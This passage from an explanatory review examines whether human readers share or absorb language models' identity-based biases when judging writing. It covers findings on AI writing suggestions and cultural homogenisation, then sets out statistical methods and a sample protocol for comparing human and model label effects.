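If readers treat a model's marks in the same way, they will adopt its preferences more readily when they already lean in that direction. It would then be hard to tell whether readers had adopted the model's preferences or already shared them.

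The experiment may understate how much people rely on suggestions, because participants got a warning if they used them for more than 90% of a story. Of those who had suggestions, 28.5% got this warning. But Baumler and Daumé argue that a real keyboard would push people away from stereotypes less than theirs did, because no company is likely to sell one whose suggestions always go against stereotypes.

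AI suggestions can also change how people write about their own culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short personal pieces, not fiction, about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

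The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. When writers used the suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Most of the shift was towards the American style. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which rarely mention anything specific to a country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

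Some details also disappeared. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The Indian participants' writing could have changed without their adopting American tastes, because about half of the text in their pieces came directly from the model. A lasting change in preference would have to show up when participants wrote again without suggestions, but neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Baumler and Daumé asked them to do so.

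Other research gives mixed evidence on whether such changes last. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views towards the model's. Baumler and Daumé describe a rental-home experiment in which an AI's explanations made people's bids more biased against Black hosts, but only while the AI was giving advice.

### Noticing a bias doesn't always stop people from following it

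People who recognise a slant may still accept it if the AI is useful in other ways. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs had involved AI. With AI help, writers seemed more competent, more opinionated and more demographically privileged. After learning about these changes, the writers objected to many of them but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

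That experiment concerns political opinions, but it raises a problem for judging stories too. If AI help makes a writer seem to belong to a more privileged group, readers could be reacting to an identity the writer doesn't have, even without an author label.

Baumler and Daumé review two studies of decision-making in which AI explanations that drew attention to gender had different effects. In one, people assessing loan applications were more likely to notice unfairness when the explanation mentioned gender, but their decisions became less fair overall. In the other, people matched biographies to occupations. Explanations that highlighted gendered words made them trust the AI's fairness less, disagree with it more and go against stereotypes.

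In both cases, the explanation gave people a chance to see the bias. Readers of a model's verdict on a story often wouldn't have that chance, because author labels that changed the verdict rarely appear in the model's explanation.

### What happens when readers see a model's marks

No one seems to have tested whether seeing a model's identity-linked scores changes how readers rate creative work. The experiments on judgements used faces, dots and pictures instead of writing, and the experiments on writing suggestions didn't test judgements. It also appears that no one has tested whether readers can spot bias in a list of a model's scores. They couldn't spot it from a single score, just as they couldn't from a single story, because a 6 for a woman's story might be what the story deserves.

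People took on about 8% of the algorithm's bias in the main dot experiment and about 75% of the AI's bias by the end of the face experiment. If readers adopted similar shares of GPT-4o-mini's 0.137-point preference for Black over Asian authors in the news experiment by Cheong and colleagues, their own ratings would shift by roughly 0.01 to 0.10 points. Even the larger shift is well below what that experiment could reliably have detected in its readers.

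Models could influence readers more in how they respond to labels that credit a human or an AI. In the study by Haverals and Martin, these labels shifted models' choices about 20 points more than readers' choices, so a reader who adopted a quarter of that difference would shift by about five more points.

The effect on a particular writer could also be much larger than an average suggests. If a model raised one story's mark because of a name and lowered another's, the changes could cancel out, leaving no overall preference for readers to learn. But an editor who saw those two marks before reading might still trust them. In the face experiment, people changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs. If editors did the same with manuscripts, a name could decide which story they chose, even if it had affected only the model's mark.

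## How to design and interpret a comparison of human and model bias

Few experiments have given the same texts to people and to language models, and their designs differ greatly. Here are four of them.

| Study | What carried the identity | Texts | People | Models | Measure | Tested the human–model difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Prompt behind each story (race, gender, sexual orientation) | 50 sets of stories | 3 | 3 | Choice of the best story | No test reported |
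| Cheong and colleagues | Author profile (race, gender) | 1 article | 1,970 | 2 | Ratings from 1 to 7 | No, separate analyses |
| Haverals and Martin | Label crediting a human or an AI | 30 pairs | 556 | 13 | Choice of the better match to a style | Yes |
| *Once Upon a Bias* | Child's gender in the prompt | 50 pairs | 3 | 1 | Five-point comparison of emphasis | No, only agreement |

*Once Upon a Bias* measured agreement on individual pairs, not whether the model and the reviewers leaned the same way overall.

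A convincing comparison needs many readers and many texts. Cheong and colleagues had by far the most readers but only one text, while two of the other studies had 50 sets of texts but only three readers.

### The quantity to estimate

Suppose readers give the library-book story an average of 5.1 out of 10 when its author line names a Black woman and 5.0 when it names a white woman, while a model gives it 6.3 and 6.0.

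label effect in people: H = 5.1 − 5.0 = 0.1

label effect in the model: M = 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3

difference: D = M − H = 0.2

The model's greater generosity doesn't affect D, because each label effect compares a judge only with itself. D also shows the direction of the difference, unlike a comparison of two Affinity Bias Scores, and it doesn't grow just because one judge made fewer choices. But D requires stories with identical wording under both labels, so it can't be calculated from stories written under different identity prompts.

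A gap of 0.2 points may not matter equally for human and model judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's marks for the four human-written documents. When marks cluster like this, a small change can move a story past many others in the ranking. Researchers can account for this by reporting each label effect both in points and relative to how much that judge's average marks vary between stories.

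Whether a label seems to affect people or a model more can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a label raises a story's share of people's choices from 50% to 60% and its share of a model's choices from 90% to 95%. The effect on people is larger in percentage points, but the effect on the model is larger in odds, which grow by a factor of 2.1 for the model and 1.5 for people. Researchers need to choose the scale before they see the data.

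When judges choose between stories, a consistent judge can also look more biased than an erratic one with the same bias. For example, a person and a model might both value a story 0.14 points more under one label. If the person's opinion of a story varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, they will choose the story with the favoured label over an equally good one 53% of the time. If the model's opinion varies with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, it will do so 63% of the time.

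In the study by Haverals and Martin, models' preference for human labels was 2.5 times as strong as readers'. This may be partly because the models also reacted more strongly to the writing itself. In the blind condition, the share of choices that went to GPT-4's text varied between styles with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points for models and 20 for readers. Relative to that variation, the models' label effect was about 1.7 times the readers'.

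### Why "significant in models, not in people" is not enough

Suppose an experiment finds a label effect of 0.14 in a model, with a standard error of 0.03, and 0.10 in readers, with a standard error of 0.08. Only the model's effect is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that only the model has a preference. The two estimates are close, and the readers' is less precise. The news experiment had the same problem, because it was too small to reliably detect preferences as strong as the models' in its readers.

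The right test is of D itself. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, its standard error is

SE(D) = √(SE<sub>H</sub>² + SE<sub>M</sub>²) = √(0.08² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.085

D is 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.21, so there is no evidence of a difference. Statisticians call this an interaction test because it checks whether the label's effect depends on whether the judge is a person or a model. In a regression, D is the coefficient on the product of the label and judge variables.

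Haverals and Martin ran such a test, but they counted repeated answers from the same model as separate responses. Comparing their results style by style avoids that problem. Subtracting the readers' label effect from the models' in each of the 30 styles gives an average difference of 20.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 27. The conclusion that models reacted more strongly than readers, measured in percentage points, is still well supported.

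A non-significant interaction doesn't show that people and models are alike, since a small study will often miss a real difference. To show similarity, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then check whether the 90% interval for D lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. (It is a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

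In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18. With an equivalence margin of 0.07, half the size of the model's preference, the result is inconclusive because it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With a margin of 0.2, the result would count as equivalence, but it would be weak evidence of a shared preference, because readers with no preference at all would differ from the model by only 0.14 and also count as equivalent. The margin has to be well below the preference that people supposedly share.

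Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of showing it when the true difference is zero, the standard error of D must be about a third of the equivalence margin.

### When every average is zero

Even a precise estimate of D can miss most of what is going on. Suppose a label raises a model's mark for story A by 0.3 points and lowers its mark for story B by 0.3. Readers could respond in several ways:

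| Judge | Effect on story A | Effect on story B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Readers who match the model | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Readers who oppose it | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Readers who ignore the label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D is zero in all three cases, so a large enough experiment would pass an equivalence test in each. The remedy is to calculate the label effect separately for each story, once for people and once for the model, and then correlate the two sets of effects. The correlation is +1 if readers match the model and −1 if they oppose it. A real study needs dozens of stories. Two can only illustrate the idea, because any two points lie on a straight line.

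Random error pulls this correlation towards zero. The reliability of a set of label effects is the share of their variation between stories that is real. The correlation a study can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in people × reliability in the model)

Reliability will usually be much lower for people, because each story has a limited number of readers, while a model can judge it as often as the researchers like. If reliability is 0.3 for people and 0.9 for the model, even perfect agreement would produce a correlation of only about 0.52, the square root of 0.3 × 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.5 would look moderate but be close to that maximum.

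Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the readers into two random halves and calculating every story's label effect in each half. If the two sets of effects correlate at *r*, the reliability for all the readers is 2*r* / (1 + *r*). A correlation of 0.18 gives a reliability of about 0.3.

For example, in Haverals and Martin's study of human and AI labels, the label effect for the version in West Indian dialect was about 30 percentage points in both readers and models. For the Cockney version, it was 12 points in readers and 67 in models. Across all 30 styles, the effects in readers and models correlate at about 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.66.

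The observed correlation between readers' and models' label effects may be weak because only about 30 readers judged each style in each condition. Chance alone would make the readers' label effects vary between styles with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the actual standard deviation is 13. The reliability of the readers' label effects is therefore only about 0.2. The models' reliability is above 0.8, so even a perfect match would give an observed correlation of only about 0.4. The estimate of the readers' reliability is very uncertain, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to perfect.

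### Stories are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know how a label affects stories in general, not just the ones in the experiment. A suitable analysis treats both the readers and the stories as samples from larger populations:

rating = story's usual mark + reader's generosity + label × (average label effect + story's departure + reader's departure) + noise

The label is 1 for one author identity and 0 for the other. A story's or reader's departure is the difference between the label's effect for that story or reader and its average effect. Statisticians call these departures random effects. They are crossed when each reader rates several stories and each story has several readers. Leaving out the stories' departures means assuming that the label has the same effect on every story.

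Suppose the label effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, the figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the four documents in *Same Text, Different Filename*. The uncertainty this adds to the average effect is 0.22 divided by the square root of the number of texts:

| Texts | Standard error from the choice of texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
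| 40 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.022 |

Adding more readers or model runs can't reduce these uncertainties. An experiment with one text and a million readers would measure the label's effect on that text almost perfectly, but would still leave an uncertainty of 0.22 points about its effect on other texts.

Averaged over the four documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored "Chen" 0.05 points lower than "Sergey", with a published 95% interval of −0.085 to −0.016. That interval is narrow because it treats every mark as separate evidence, although the gap differed widely between documents. Treating the documents as a sample of four widens the interval to roughly −0.42 to +0.32, so the result is almost no evidence of which name Claude would favour on other texts. Popov's second experiment avoids this problem by using 30 writing briefs, instead of individual marks, as the unit of analysis.

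When people and a model judge the same stories, some of this uncertainty can cancel out of D. This happens only if they react similarly to each story, so that an unusual selection of stories shifts H and M together.

### A thousand runs of one model are not a thousand readers

A second reader brings a different taste. A second run of the same model brings mostly the same taste again, plus some randomness. In the study by Haverals and Martin, any two of a model's three runs agreed 78% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, which makes the correlation between runs (ρ) about 0.56. The number of independent answers that *k* runs are worth is

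k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8, however many times the model runs. Repeated runs are still useful because they measure that model's own label effect more precisely, but they don't add to the evidence about models in general.

The number of models a study needs depends on its claim. A publisher that has bought one manuscript-scoring program needs to test only that program. A claim about language models as a class needs many models, each counted as one observation. Haverals and Martin's result meets this stricter standard. They report each model's label effect as Cohen's *h*, a standardised difference between two percentages, and it ranges from 0.40 to 1.50 across 13 models. When each model counts once, the average is about 0.73, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.92. The effect for readers is 0.28, which is below that interval.

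Even the 13 models are not a random sample, since they come from eight companies and were probably trained on much of the same text. The two models in the news experiment are far too few to show what is typical of language models.

### Which people should the models match?

"People" can mean students, critics, editors or online survey respondents, and a model's judgements may be closer to one group's than another's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 models with different groups of human annotators. The 7,210 texts were Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, tweets rated for intimacy and workplace emails rated for politeness, not creative writing.

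They compared whole sets of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of one comment from 1 to 5. The men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The researchers' measure of similarity is

similarity = 1 − (sum of |P<sub>k</sub> − Q<sub>k</sub>| for k = 1 to 4) / 4

where P<sub>k</sub> and Q<sub>k</sub> are the shares of each group's ratings at or below point *k*. For this comment the differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the similarity is 0.75, although comparing the averages would suggest a perfect match.

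When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were generally closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. The difference between the models' similarity to white annotators and their similarity to Black annotators averaged 0.047 for finished models and 0.089 for early versions trained only to predict text. The annotators' gender made almost no difference.

If the same is true of fiction, whether people seem to share a model's preferences could depend on which readers are chosen for the panel. About 98% of the readers in Haverals and Martin's study had a university degree. A panel like that may make models look more like the general public than they are.

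Content moderation shows a similar pattern. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that, on three of its four datasets, models matched women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most and men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa least. On the fourth, the groups they resembled varied by model.

Trying to fill a gap in a panel by telling a model to judge as a member of the missing group can make the model's ratings less like that group's. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling finished models to answer as a Black annotator made their ratings less like those of Black annotators, especially for offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, yet telling models to answer as an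 Asian annotator raised their politeness ratings.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From Fallback to Frontline*, arguing that models can predict a group's average opinion better than individual people can, even members of the group, and that the conditions for this are common. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one person is often a poor guide to a group's average. But a comparison with simulated readers can't establish whether people share models' preferences, because a match might only show that the model simulating the readers resembles the model being tested.

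The best panel consists of the people whose judgement the model would replace or influence, such as teachers for school essays, editors for manuscripts, and regular readers for a fiction website. Researchers should also report results for each group of readers. If half of the readers favour Black authors and the other half favour white authors to the same degree, the overall label effect is zero, and a model with no preference would match that average while resembling neither half.

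### Making the label noticeable without giving the game away

Models process every line of a prompt, but people skip things, so a difference between their label effects can come from attention, not taste.

Making the label stronger can give judges other reasons to trust an author, as the added expertise may have done in the study by Cheong and colleagues. A better approach is to keep the label plain and make sure people read it, for example by asking them where the author lives before they start the story. They would then have to look at the author line, but the question wouldn't draw attention to race.

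Researchers should ask about the author's race or gender after the last rating, so that the questions can't influence the ratings. The main analysis should include readers who answer these questions wrongly. The label itself can affect whether someone remembers the author, so dropping readers who forget may leave two groups that are no longer comparable. The same applies to readers who guess the purpose of the study. Results that exclude either group of readers are useful as an additional check.

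Researchers need to check models too, because a label can fail to reach them. Popov planned to show models the name of an uploaded file, but the service he used to access the models removed filenames, so *Same Text, Different Filename* put the filenames in the prompt text instead. In the news experiment, one model may have been unable to see the authors' photographs. Giving each model the same prompt in a separate conversation and asking who wrote the text would reveal both problems.

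A control label makes a result of "no effect" easier to interpret. For example, some judges could see a line saying that the author has won a major literary prize. If that doesn't change readers' ratings, they probably weren't paying attention to the author line, so the lack of a racial preference in their ratings is weak evidence that they have none. Comparing two names from the same group helps interpret an apparent preference, since it shows how much a model's ratings change when any name changes.

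People are less likely to guess a study's purpose if they see only one author, or if the authors differ in several ways at once, such as home town, occupation and age. The rest of the questionnaire can also reveal the purpose. Haverals and Martin kept the word "AI" out of everything readers in the blind condition saw, and asked only the other readers about their use of AI tools.

Models can also guess a study's purpose, as they usually did with Vohra and Ravikiran's identical applications. Showing a model one story per conversation makes the comparison less obvious. Researchers can also ask a separate copy of the model what the prompt seems to be testing, though its answer won't prove what affected the marks.

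### One story at a time, or two

People and models should do the same task. If people rate single stories and a model chooses between two stories with different labels, a difference in the results may come from the task rather than from a difference in bias.

Ratings of single stories are a better main measure of racial and gender bias than choices between paired stories. If some judges rate the story without a label, the ratings can show whether a label raises one group's marks or lowers another's. Single ratings also avoid placing a Black and a white author next to each other, and are less likely to make a consistent judge look more biased than an inconsistent one. Pairs are worth adding when the real decision is a choice between stories, as in a writing competition.

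Comparing stories in pairs also introduces position bias, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists among the known biases of model judges. Each label should therefore appear first equally often, and each model should see every pair in both orders. Rating stories one at a time avoids this problem for models, but people still rate their stories in sequence. A dull story may benefit from following a terrible one, so each reader should get a different random order.

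### A sample protocol

The following experiment compares how readers and models respond to stories labelled as written by Black women or white women. Labelling every author as a woman keeps gender constant.

1. Commission 40 stories of about 400 words from human writers, on varied subjects and in varied styles. Keep them offline so that no model can have learned from them.
2. Choose ten names for each group. Test beforehand that people associate them with the intended race, and match them for how common they are and for the age and social class they suggest.
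3. Write a short author line for each story with a name, a home town and an occupation. Change only the name, and give every story names from both groups equally often.
4. Recruit 2,000 people who regularly read fiction, with enough from each racial group to report separate results. Each person rates the quality of four stories from 0 to 10, one at a time and in random order. Two of the stories have a Black woman's name and two have a white woman's.
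5. Ask where the author lives before each story. After the last rating, ask what the study was about, and only then ask about the authors' race.
6. Give the same stories, author lines and question to eight models from different companies. Each model rates every story 30 times under each label, in separate conversations.
7. Show another 300 readers, and the same models, the stories with and without a line saying that the author won a major literary prize.
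8. Before collecting any data, publish the plan for the analysis, including the margin for equivalence. Estimate H, M and D with crossed random effects for readers and stories, and report each model's results as well as the average.
9. Correlate the label effects in readers and models across the 40 stories, and correct the result for reliability.
10. Repeat the analysis using only the first story each reader saw. At that point they had no other author to compare with, so they were less likely to have guessed the purpose.

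Paying the readers would cost about $10,000 before fees at the rate Haverals and Martin paid, $4.50 for a task that typically took 17 minutes. The models' 19,200 ratings for the main comparison would cost much less, since Popov paid less than $50 for 25,920 ratings.

Each story would have about 100 human ratings under each label. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and label effects vary between stories by 0.22 points for both people and models, the standard error of D for a single model would be at most about 0.07. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 points, or of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.2. It could therefore check whether readers share a half-point preference, but not a preference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

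Halving the margin to 0.1 would take roughly 200 stories and 6,000 readers. With 40 stories, the correlation would also be imprecise. If readers matched a model perfectly, the expected correlation before correction would be about 0.58, which is easy to distinguish from zero with that many stories. If the true correlation were 0.5, the expected correlation before correction would be only about 0.29, which would often be indistinguishable from zero.

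### How to read the results

| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| D is equivalent to zero within a small margin, and the corrected correlation is high | Readers mirror the model on stories like these | Why they agree, or whether readers would follow the model's marks |
| D is equivalent to zero, but the correlation is near zero or negative | The averages match, but readers and the model favour the label on different stories | That either of them ignores the author's name |
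| Both average effects are close to zero and barely vary between stories | Neither readers nor the model react much to these labels | That neither reacts to identity in the plot, characters or style |
| Both effects go the same way, and the model's is significantly larger | The model has a stronger version of the readers' preference | That readers who noticed the name would have a weaker preference than the model |
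| The effects are clearly in opposite directions | Readers and the model favour different groups | Which of them is the better judge of writing |
| The model's effect is significant, the readers' is not, and D is not | The model has a preference | That readers don't share it |
| D is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero | The study was too small to settle the question | Anything definite about mirroring |

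The prize label can change how we should interpret any result in which readers seem to have no preference. If the prize raises the models' marks but not the readers', either the readers missed the author line or they care less than models about who wrote a story. Their answers about where the authors live would help show which explanation is right. If most readers answered correctly and still ignored the prize, their indifference to the author's race is more likely to be genuine.
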